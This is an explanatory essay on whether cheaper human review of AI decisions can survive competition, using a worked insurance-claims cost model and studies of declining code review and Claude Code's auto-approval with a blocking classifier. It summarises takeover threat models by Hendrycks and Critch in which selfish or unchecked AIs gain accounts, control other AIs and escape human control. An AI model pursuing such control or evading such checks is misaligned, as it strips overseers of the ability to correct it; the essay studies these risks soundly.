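# Making human oversight of AI cheap enough to survive competition

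## What a human check costs, and when a firm will pay for it

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does. One argument about AI risk holds that firms take people out of decisions mainly because human checking is slow and expensive, so technical work that makes checking cheaper could keep people involved. A rival view holds that competition will eventually remove every human step, however cheap it becomes. Which of them is right depends first on what a check costs the firm and what the firm gets back.

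A human check is a person's review of an AI decision or output, before or after it takes effect. In a hypothetical insurance office, an AI system decides each claim for $0.50 and errs in 2% of cases. Each error costs the firm $100 in rework, complaints and lost customers, and costs the claimant $300, for a total of $400. A reviewer costs the firm $0.75 a minute and spends four minutes on a claim, so a check costs $3.00. The reviewer finds and corrects 60% of the errors, a share called the catch rate.

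### Four costs in one check

The $3.00 is the reviewer's pay and nothing else. But the claim also sits in a queue until somebody gets to it, the reviewer could have been doing other work, and once in a while the reviewer will "correct" a decision that was right. Per decision checked, the whole cost is:

C = w·t + a·t + d·q + (1 − e)·f·h

Pay is w·t, where w is what a minute of the reviewer's time costs the firm, including overheads, and t is the length of the review in minutes. Attention is a·t, where a is what that minute would have been worth in its best other use, beyond the pay. Delay is d·q, where d is what the firm loses for each minute the decision waits and q is the number of minutes it waits. The last term, wrongful reversals, is (1 − e)·f·h, where e is the AI's error rate, f is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, and h is what each such reversal costs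 the firm. C excludes the AI's own $0.50 because the firm pays it with or without a review.

For clerks, a is close to zero because the firm can easily hire more of them. For a senior engineer or a specialist doctor, a may well exceed w, because the firm can't hire another one by next month and each hour of checking takes an hour from work that only that person can do.

Delay grows much faster than workload. In the simplest textbook model of a queue (one reviewer, random arrivals, review times that vary at random), the average wait before a review starts is the review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. If reviews take four minutes on average, claims wait an average of four minutes when the reviewer is busy half the day, 36 minutes at 90% busy, and 76 minutes at 95%. So each further cut a firm makes to its review staff adds more delay than the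 last, and a firm that wants short queues has to pay reviewers to be idle for part of the day. Whether a 76-minute wait matters depends on d. It hardly matters for an insurance claim, but it would make the check useless for a card payment at a shop counter.

When an AI is usually right, even a low rate of wrongful reversals can cancel the benefit of a human check, because there are far more correct decisions to overturn than errors to fix. Suppose the AI gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong and the reviewer catches 12 of those errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions, that adds about ten new errors, for a net reduction of about two. At a wrongful reversal rate of roughly 1.2%, the check adds as many errors as it removes, and the office has spent $3,000 without reducing errors. Wrongful reversals are also the hardest of the four costs to measure, because somebody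 has to know which decisions were right. The claims example sets a, d and f to zero, which makes the check look better than it is.

### What firms and researchers have measured

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, an article for managers, estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running cost of a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, "frequently" make up another 20 to 25%. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, repeated these figures with less qualification in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. The estimate uses token prices from early July 2026 and excludes the fixed costs of infrastructure and of the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey names no banks, sample or method in its text, and it advises companies on redesigning this kind of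 work. The estimate is best read as an experienced consultant's rule of thumb for one kind of job.

Taken at face value, it means the bank pays roughly three to four times as much for the people watching the agent as for the model. This can be true even if people read only some of the conversations. For customer onboarding, a related job, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. Reviewing even a small share can cost more than the AI itself. In the claims office, checking one claim in five would average $0.60 a claim, compared with $0.50 for the AI. McKinsey therefore advises managers to stop fixating on token prices and to redesign the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler.

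In the same article's example of a customer opening a bank account, however, five to seven agents do the work while two to four teams of people oversee them, and the total cost still falls from about $50 to $150 per customer to about $10 to $30. A bank that kept its reviewers would therefore spend far less than before. The pressure to drop them comes from competing with a rival that uses the agents without the reviewers.

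Delay and attention are harder to price, and some of the most detailed data come from a very untypical firm. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied staff at the company that makes the Claude models. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the study drew on internal data and 17 interviews, and two of its four authors are Anthropic economists, while the other two work at MIT and the software company Atlassian. By August 2026, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Agents waiting for a person's input accounted for about 80% of elapsed time in those sessions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*). The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to setting up, directing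 and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what the agents produce.

The 80% figure overstates that bottleneck, probably by a lot. Elapsed time includes lunch, meetings, nights and weekends, so an agent that stops at six in the evening and gets its answer at nine the next morning is counted as waiting fifteen hours. A 40-hour week covers only 24% of the week's 168 hours. An employee who kept sessions open around the clock, and answered every request instantly while at work, could still show agents waiting about three-quarters of the time if those agents stopped whenever the employee left. Waiting itself also costs little, since an idle agent uses no tokens. The firm loses the value of having the result sooner, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*,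 rightly complains that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. In the formula's terms, Wilmers and colleagues gave a generous estimate of q and left d unknown.

The attention term has firmer support. At six agent hours per human hour, a person who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read what their agents write, assuming 250 words a minute, and Hochstein discussed the results by department. Reading a week's output would take an employee 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer working 40 hours a week could read less than a tenth of it. Reading time could overstate the work of checking, because nobody has to read every line an agent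 produces to check its result, or understate it, because reading a line of code does not establish that the code works. But no plausible correction would reduce 424 hours to 40.

Requests for human attention are also poorly sorted by urgency. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents raise the same alarm over trivial problems as over emergencies, so the engineer has to look at each request to find out whether it matters. This sorting takes time, which a firm will miss if it counts only the minutes spent on review.

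An earlier survey helps to explain why measured checking times may look better than they are. Anthropic (2025) questioned 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and more than half said that they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. What they did hand over was mostly work they could check quickly. One respondent praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". People pick the tasks with a small t first, in other words, so an average over the tasks they have already delegated understates what checking the rest would cost. (These were self-reports, from people who work for the vendor, about models that Anthropic has since replaced several times over.)

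*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record for a firm outside the AI laboratories. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, through 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, with no spending limit on AI tools. The study estimated the tools' effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting them with the trend among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The study's more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

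The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews in which a person wrote at least one comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without comments stayed at about half. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three reviews a month both before and after the surge, and practically all of the added load went into silent approvals.

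Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among merged pull requests that got a substantive human review, the slowest tenth took 63 hours or more from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall cycle time recovered because more changes skipped human review, not because careful reviews got faster.

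The size of the effect on output is uncertain because the developers chose when to adopt the tools, and He and colleagues present their case, an AI-friendly firm with open-ended tool budgets, as an upper bound rather than an average. The review figures are a single time series for one company, with no comparison group. He and colleagues also found no rise in reverted changes or follow-up fixes, and they claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. These measures don't show that the lost reviews were worthless, because they miss outages, defects that take longer to appear, and code that nobody understands a year later.

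Tokens are not always a small part of the cost. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who wrote pull requests, up from $42 the previous July. That is roughly $19 per pull request, or the cost of about 25 minutes of a reviewer's time at the claims office's rate. McKinsey also treats coding as an exception. The three- or four-to-one ratio of people costs to token costs applies to customer service in a bank, not to software.

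A wider sample suggests that He's company is following a common path. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI throughout, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which hints that a modest number of prolific people account for it. Contributors the paper classes as fleet operators had review rates below 30%, but their rate was only about 50% even in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. Some of the difference therefore comes from who these people are and some from what they do with AI, and the data don't separate the two cleanly.

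The EU's AI Act requires firms that use high-risk AI systems to put competent people in charge of overseeing them. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that the time spent on this would cost a user about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use. Counting a euro as a dollar, that would pay for 1,700 to 2,700 of the claims office's four-minute checks, while an office with 100,000 claims a year would spend $300,000 on checking them all. The Commission's figure amounts to two to three and a half hours a week. That is enough for a person on the loop, who watches the system and steps in on exceptions. At any office with a high volume of decisions, it is far too little for a person in the loop, who approves each one. The figure is also a forecast from before firms ran today's kind of agents. Anyone who cites it as the cost of human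 oversight should say which kind of oversight it would pay for.

### The firm's rule

Without a check, each claim costs the claims office $0.50 for the AI, plus its losses from errors. If L is the loss the firm itself bears from one error, the expected loss per claim is e × L, or 0.02 × $100 = $2.00, and the total is $2.50. With the check, each claim costs $0.50 for the AI and $3.00 for the reviewer, plus the firm's losses from errors the reviewer misses. If k is the catch rate, the expected loss from missed errors is e × (1 − k) × L, or 0.02 × 0.4 × $100 = $0.80, and the total is $4.30.

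Subtract one total from the other and the AI's price drops out, along with the errors that nobody catches in either case. The firm should keep the check if

C < e × k × L

that is, if the check costs less than the error rate times the catch rate times the loss the firm itself bears. The right-hand side is the break-even cost, the highest cost per decision at which the check still pays for the firm that runs it. For the claims office it is 0.02 × 0.6 × $100 = $1.20. The check costs $3.00. The firm loses $1.80 on every claim it checks, and a manager who looks at the numbers will drop the check without any ill will towards claimants.

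The check saves the firm $1.20 a claim, which covers 1.6 minutes of review at $0.75 a minute. To break even, the reviewer would have to do in 1.6 minutes what now takes four, with the same catch rate, which would be hard because a reviewer in a hurry may miss more. Catching every error in the current four minutes wouldn't be enough, since that would save the firm $2.00 a claim and still cost $3.00. The check would break even if the error rate rose to 5%, or if a rule or a contract made the firm bear $250 of each $400 error instead of $100.

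If the AI improves and errs in 1% of cases, the break-even cost of a check halves to $0.60, or 48 seconds of review. Each improvement in the AI lowers what a firm will pay to have someone check its work, so checks must keep getting cheaper for firms to keep paying for them. Whether every human step eventually gets priced out, as the rival view holds, depends on how long the cost of checking can keep falling.

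The rule omits some factors, most of which favour the check. Code review also spreads knowledge of the code among coworkers, as He and colleagues point out. Pan notes that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. A firm that fears one ruinous error more than many small ones will pay more than the break-even price for a check, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

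To apply the rule, a manager also needs to know e and k, and the firm often learns them from the review itself. Once the firm drops the review, it hears only about errors that lead to complaints. If the AI then gets worse at some new type of claim, the manager's spreadsheet will still show 2%.

### The loss that falls on other people

So far the claimant's $300 has played no part, because the firm doesn't pay it. Economists call this kind of cost an externality; external loss, here, is the part of the harm from an error that falls on people other than the firm that made it. Add it back and the check looks quite different. Across everyone concerned, a caught error saves $400, so the check saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $400 = $4.80 a claim. It costs $3.00. Society comes out $1.80 ahead on each claim that the firm checks, and the firm $1.80 behind. (That the two amounts match is an accident of the numbers.)

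| Minutes per check | Cost of the check | Firm's gain or loss per claim | Society's gain or loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.75 | +$0.45 | +$4.05 |
| 1.6 | $1.20 | $0.00 | +$3.60 |
| 4 | $3.00 | −$1.80 | +$1.80 |
| 6.4 | $4.80 | −$3.60 | $0.00 |
| 8 | $6.00 | −$4.80 | −$1.20 |

The table assumes a 60% catch rate throughout, and "society" includes the firm. A check that takes between 1.6 and 6.4 minutes is worth its cost to society but not to the firm, so the firm won't pay for it. At four minutes per claim, dropping the check on 100,000 claims gains the firm $180,000 and costs claimants $360,000.

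The two break-even costs differ by $3.60, which is the external loss that the check prevents on an average claim. In general, the gap is the error rate times the catch rate times the external loss per error. It doesn't depend on what the check costs. Making the check cheaper can therefore move a firm up the table to the row where checking pays, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the highest cost at which the firm would check and the highest cost at which society would want it to.

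Claimants are the insurer's own customers, but the market is unlikely to close much of the gap, because people choose an insurer years before they claim and almost nobody can observe a catch rate. If policyholders could see which insurers check their AI's decisions, and how well, they should be willing to pay up to $3.60 more per claim for an insurer that does, and the firm would then earn back the loss it had been ignoring. Where the victim is not a customer, such as a pedestrian, a job applicant, or a tenant rejected by a landlord's software, there is no price to adjust.

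The $100 average also combines two kinds of error that a firm can treat differently. Suppose that a quarter of the errors are overpayments, which cost the insurer the full $400, and three-quarters are wrongful refusals, which cost the claimant $400 and the insurer nothing. The firm's average loss is still $100, but all of its benefit from checking comes from checking approvals. A firm that follows the rule will assign whatever reviewers it keeps to approvals and leave refusals to the AI. From outside, the office would appear to have human oversight, even though nobody would be checking the refusals.

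External loss can also grow with the size of the harm, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $10 million runs a system that could do $1 billion of damage, it bears at most 1% of the worst case, however strict the courts are, and its break-even cost reflects only that 1%. This is irrelevant for most insurance claims, but it matters where the AI's errors are rare and very large, which are the cases people most want checked.

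This can happen even if a firm isn't callous. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers could see merge rates and reverts, which stayed flat as human review declined. Neither measure would have captured harm to the businesses that use the company's software, or to their customers. A manager relying on these measures would reasonably have concluded that the firm lost nothing by reviewing less.

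## How competition between firms drives out a costly check

The claims office saves $1.80 a claim by dropping its reviewers, but this example covers only one office. In a market, firms that keep the check compete for the same business as firms that don't. A firm that keeps it comes under competitive pressure, meaning the loss of customers, capital or position from bearing a cost its rivals avoid.

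The size of that pressure depends on the firm's total cost per decision, including its own losses from errors. That total is $4.30 with the full four-minute check and $2.50 without it, so the check makes a decision about 1.7 times as expensive. Comparing only running costs, $3.50 against $0.50, gives a ratio of seven because it leaves out the $1.20 that the check saves the firm in losses from errors. Neither total includes the claimants' losses, so competition pushes out the check even though it saves more than it costs when those losses are counted.

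### Copying, shrinking and failing

The check disappears fastest when firms copy each other. A manager hears that a rival handles claims for $2.50 each and stops sending claims to reviewers too. This can be very fast because the firm has nothing to build, and no firm has to close and no customer has to switch before it happens. Consultants speed it up further by giving many firms the same advice, as when McKinsey advises banks to redesign work so that fewer cases need a person.

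Customers and capital can also move to firms without reviewers. Such a firm can charge less and win business, or charge the same and earn more, which attracts investors. Managers who keep the check may never change their minds, but their firms handle a smaller share of the market each year.

Finally, once the going price for handling a claim falls below $4.30, an office with the full check loses money on every claim and must drop the check or eventually close. The new firms that replace closed offices may never have had reviewers.

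These routes need different remedies. Persuading managers that the check matters could stop the copying, but it would not stop a rival from undercutting them.

### A model of the shrinking share

Suppose that the business of firms without the check grows faster than the business of firms with it, by a yearly gap g. Let R be the ratio of firms with the check to firms without it, counting each firm by the amount of business it does. After t years,

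R(t) = R(0) × exp(−g·t)

so the ratio falls by the same proportion every year (about 18% a year if g is 0.20). The market's overall growth cancels out, which means that a boom doesn't protect the check. Copying fits the same formula if firms copy rivals they happen to come across. The rate of switching is then g times the share of firms with the check times the share without it, and g can stand for all three routes together.

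If 90% of firms start with the check, R(0) is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The share of firms with the check falls to half when R reaches 1, which takes ln 9/g years, or about 2.2/g. That is about 11 years if the gap g is 20 percentage points a year, and about 110 years if it is 2 points.

The claims example assumes that a firm handles claims for insurers at $5 each, and that each 1% of revenue in extra cost slows its growth by one percentage point a year. This growth effect is illustrative and could be much stronger or weaker in a real market. The table also assumes that the catch rate stays at 60% however short the review is.

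| Minutes per check | Total cost with the check | Total cost without it | Yearly growth gap, g | What happens to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4.30 | $2.50 | 36 points | Falls from 90% of firms to half in 6 years |
| 2 | $2.80 | $2.50 | 6 points | Falls from 90% to half in 37 years |
| 1.6 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 0 | Keeps its share |
| 1 | $2.05 | $2.50 | −9 points | Rises from 10% to half in 24 years |

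Halving the review time from four minutes to two keeps the check in use six times as long. The two-minute check costs $1.50 and recovers $1.20, leaving the firm $0.30 worse off than its rival instead of $1.80. The closer a check's cost is to break-even, the more each further saving extends its use. Below the break-even cost, g changes sign and competition spreads the check instead of removing it.

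This partly supports both sides of the dispute about cheap oversight. If g stays above zero, however slightly, R eventually goes to zero, as the rival view holds. But a gap of 2 points leaves about a century, during which laws, prices and the technology itself would all change, so the 110 years is not a forecast. At that pace, competition is too weak to decide the matter by itself. The claim that every human step must go also requires showing that g can never be zero or negative, which the formula doesn't do.

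The gap also depends on how much of the firm's business the check makes up. An insurer that handles its own claims and collects $1,000 in premiums for each one would lose 0.18% of its revenue by keeping the full check. On the table's assumption, the share would take about 1,200 years to fall to half, so competition hardly threatens the check. Even so, the insurer may drop it as ordinary cost-cutting, because a manager with 100,000 claims a year can see that it costs $180,000 more than it saves the firm.

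### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives a much broader account of how competition affects human control. Its argument has two premises.

Hendrycks first argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems will probably meet all three. Companies and armies want different systems, developers build new ones by copying and modifying old ones, and the more useful ones win more users. These conditions are easy to meet, and he says that musical genres and car designs also meet them. Whether selection is dominant therefore depends on how intense it is. He expects that to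 depend on how fast AIs adapt, how much they vary and how fierce the economic or international competition becomes, but he doesn't estimate how intense selection will be.

The second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. An agent is selfish in this sense if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often counts. Animals sometimes help each other, but Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind this would fail between people and much more capable AIs. For example, AIs would have no reason to trade favours with people who have nothing to offer. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and that people will lose control to them.

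In Hendrycks's account, people hand over their roles to AI in steps. AI becomes cheaper and more reliable than human labour, so firms delegate more to it. Overseers check its output carefully at first, but after months or years in which nothing needs correcting, firms remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency". They then replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, such as running a new marketing campaign based on what worked before, and give the AI bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't, much as a clothing company that insisted on manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms. In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Hendrycks lists both human cost and human unreliability among the reasons why competition reduces control, so cheaper checks would address the cost but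 not the unreliability.

In this story, firms stop checking because the check no longer finds errors. In the claims office, by contrast, reviewers still catch 12 errors in every 1,000 claims, but the firm does better without them. For this to happen, a cheaper practice only has to spread; the AI doesn't have to be selfish or outperform people. So a reader can reject the second premise and still expect competition to remove costly checks.

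The historical evidence that competition drives out costly checks is weaker than it looks. Hendrycks points out that developers moved from systems like Deep Blue, IBM's chess program with rules that people could inspect, to deep learning systems that nobody fully understands. But they gave up transparency for a very large gain in performance, since AlphaZero taught itself chess and could learn other games. That doesn't show that firms would give up a check to save 1% of their costs.

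At the other extreme, he imagines a war in which commanders see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, and certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy doesn't. The model of a slowly shrinking share doesn't fit a contest that one side can lose in an afternoon. In such a contest, even a check that costs almost nothing may cause too much delay.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs evolve selfish traits. He imagined a "production web" that begins when tech companies sell software to help managers make profitable decisions. The software can do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't automate heavily begin to fall behind. The mostly automated companies trade with one another faster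 and faster, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until together they need nothing from companies outside the web. Human staff leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. Boards can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them, and by the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, too many basic needs depend on the web to shut it down. Eventually the companies use up land, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

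Critch then retold the story with engineers automated before managers, and told it a third time with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In the first version, companies abandon human-run banks because waiting for them wastes time, so people lose that step more because of delay than because of wages. In the third, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose importance, which matters for whether legal duties can hold.

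All of the versions end the same way because, in Critch's view, the same process drives them. He calls it a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if someone drops out and doesn't depend on who performs which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person comes back. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. Likewise, in the claims market, an insurer that keeps its reviewers for moral reasons doesn't change g for other firms. A cheaper method of checking lowers g for all of them once they can use it.

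Critch proposes reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level" and finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He says more work is needed on what counts as tolerable. One way to put a number on it is to use the selection model. If at least half of firms are to keep a check for 30 years, starting from 90%, the yearly gap must stay below about 7 points. For the $5 claims handler, that allows an extra cost of about $0.37 a claim, or a review of just over two minutes.

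In the story, the more automated company wins at every step, with no numbers for how much or how quickly. It is also unclear why companies whose software serves their owners would go on producing until the owners can't breathe. The early part, where boards and managers step back to keep up with rivals, requires much less to be true than the ending does. Critch acknowledges that competition plays out differently in different industries, and that history has examples of races to the top as well as to the bottom.

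### Cowen's complaint that there is no model

The economist Tyler Cowen found Hendrycks's lack of a model baffling, as he wrote in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Since evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, he asked why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions from a string of verbal arguments. He objected in particular to Hendrycks publicly putting the chance of doom above 80%.

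A model of how firms lose human checks follows almost directly from the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites. The equation says that, when offspring copy their parents perfectly, the average value of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. If the trait is 1 for a firm that keeps the check and 0 for one that doesn't, the covariance is the share of firms with the check, times the share without it, times the difference in growth between the two groups. This is the selection model above. But Hendrycks uses the equation only to show that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology, and never puts numbers into it. Cowen's complaint applies here, because the same verbal argument fits a growth gap of 20 points, which would drive out the check in a decade, and a gap of 2 points, which would take a century.

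He also wanted any model to include two facts. The first is that people choose and recommend the AIs that please them, so for a while at least AIs will evolve to please us. That is a fair objection to the prediction that AIs will be selfish, but it is less reassuring about checks, because the insurer chooses the AI and how much review it gets, and the claimant has no say in either. Hendrycks adds that a system can spread because it only appears useful, and without a check it's hard for a buyer to tell whether it really is.

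The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which whoever delegates a task (the principal) rewards whoever performs it (the agent) according to results. Cowen suggested that such contracts might get ideal behaviour out of AIs that don't mind risk. AIs that do mind it will shirk somewhat but still do a good deal of work, and people can stop investing in those that shirk altogether. But rewarding results requires somebody to see them. An insurer can't penalise an AI, or the company that sold it, for a wrongful refusal that nobody discovers. So these contracts still need some human or mechanical checking, though perhaps of only a sample of cases.

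### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute the step from selection to selfishness. They point out that Lewontin's conditions are also met when a breeder does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most breeds are friendly because people kill aggressive dogs or don't breed from them. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then a narrower one, blind selection, to predict selfishness. They say AI is closer to the domesticated case, because GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild, and people decide which systems to develop and release.

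Hendrycks replies in his appendix that the people doing the selecting are seldom free to select what they'd like. They pick whatever keeps them competitive, and if one developer removes a selfish but useful trait, another will keep it. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results nobody intended, but deny that it favours selfishness in particular. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a plain-language version of the argument, adds that even rival states want powerful AIs, but not ones that turn on their makers.

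Boudry and Friederich seem to have the stronger argument about selfishness, but Hendrycks has the stronger one about human checks. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that breeding produces whatever the breeder wants, and they warn that a domesticated AI needn't be safe. A manager who wants claims handled for $2.50 is selecting as a breeder does, and the human reviewer is what gets removed. The check can therefore disappear through deliberate choices, without blind selection.

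The domestication argument also depends on people remaining in charge. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, selection could well make them dangerous. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, went further and called Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in living things. To prevent this, people must keep control over which systems get copied and released. Those decisions are also human checks that take time, and rivals can skip them. If competition wears these checks away, the domestication argument no longer gives grounds for reassurance.

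Their evidence that competition can improve safety comes from aviation and nuclear power. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about crashes, airlines have reputations to protect, and regulators set standards. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Hendrycks also considers aviation a success, but he credits regulation, and it is hard to separate its effect from that of competition. Nuclear power supports the market explanation even less. Boudry attributes much of its safety to public fear of radiation, and complains that the resulting rules have made reactors slow and expensive to build.

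An airline passenger is also in a different position from an insurance claimant. The passenger pays for the ticket and would die in a crash, and crashes make the news. A wrongly refused claim is private, and the claimant may not know that the refusal was wrong.

### What weakens the pressure

In the model, anything that shrinks g helps a check to survive. High margins are the most obvious protection. At $5 a claim, the handler with the full check makes $0.70 and can stay in business, whereas at $4 it would lose $0.30. But its rival makes $2.50 at $5, and the handler's owners may notice the difference. High margins therefore protect the check for as long as those owners accept lower profits.

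Having few rivals helps for a similar reason, because there are fewer lower-cost firms to copy or lose customers to. In Hendrycks's optimistic story, a single well-meaning laboratory sells human-level AI at a price low enough to discourage anyone else from building it, and can therefore make it safe. He thinks this is highly improbable. The number of rivals is only a rough guide to competitive pressure, since two or three large firms may fight harder than twenty small ones. With so few firms, one manager's decision can also suddenly change the share of firms that keep the check by a third or a half.

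Buyers who value the check can close the gap entirely by paying more for it. If insurers would pay the claims handler $1.80 more for a claim that a person had reviewed, the full check would stay competitive. If only a third of them would pay, the check could survive in that third of the market while disappearing from the rest. Insurers would need a way to tell a real review from one in which the reviewer just clicks "approve". The airlines' record also suggests that buyers exert the most pressure when failures are public.

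Slow copying is the least dependable of these protections. Boudry and Friederich stress that companies borrow freely from each other's products, especially where developers publish their models. They count this as a reason to think AI development less Darwinian, since lines of descent become tangled. But borrowing also threatens a costly check, because a cost-saving practice can spread across the whole market even if no firm grows or fails. Fast copying would also spread a check that pays for itself, but dropping a check is easier than restoring one. A firm can stop reviewing claims within a day, while starting again requires it to hire and train people and find out how often its AI has been wrong in the meantime. A cheaper method of checking will therefore do much more good if it arrives before the reviewers have left.

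## Other reasons people are taken out of decisions

The claims office drops its reviewers because they cost more than they save the firm. Making review cheap enough would solve that problem, but people are also taken out of decisions for at least four other reasons, and lowering the cost would do little about most of them.

| Why the person goes | What the firm or user gains | Would a cheaper check keep the person? |
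|---|---|---|
| Pay | Lower wage costs | Yes, once the check costs less than break-even |
| Delay | Faster decisions | Only if the check is also quicker, and not where rivals act faster than people can react |
| Added errors | Fewer good decisions overturned | No, unless the person also becomes more accurate |
| Boredom or inconvenience | Relief from a dull or disruptive task | Only if there are fewer or easier requests |
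| Interference | Nobody left who can refuse or object | No |

The cost of paying reviewers and the delay they add often go together, but they need different remedies. Cheaper reviewers don't work any faster. Hiring more of them shortens the queue, but each review still takes as long as a person needs to notice a problem and respond.

Making human review cheaper helps least when the owner doesn't want people to interfere. Suppose an insurer keeps the money whenever it wrongly refuses a $400 claim. A reviewer who corrects a refusal then costs the firm $400, so the firm would be better off without the review even if it were free, and it would lose more if the reviewer caught more errors. Owners may also want to get rid of staff who can disobey an order, report it to a regulator or go on strike. They rarely admit this, and removing staff usually saves their salaries too, so this motive is hard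 to distinguish from a wish to save money.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By then many people had stopped approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off, and 62% of users had either turned them off at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

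In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A second AI model, a classifier, now checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks the user for approval again.

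Pay explains almost none of this, because a click takes only a second or two and no one budgets wages for it. Anthropic offers two explanations in a text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users gradually come to trust the agent, and some may be replacing a default setting they never wanted. An engineer in the company's 2025 staff survey gave an example of growing trust. The engineer had first used Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes, later followed it even on the daily commute, and had come to use Claude Code in a similar way.

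Boredom and delay also contributed. Respondents to that survey told Anthropic that, on average, 44% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. People who are glad to hand over a dull task are unlikely to enjoy watching an agent do it. Each approval request also stops the agent until the user answers. Anthropic reports that employees who use automatic approval at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, but they chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway.

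Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, compared with 3% of individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found a similar division, with people making about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, so the people best able to judge each step let more steps pass between instructions.

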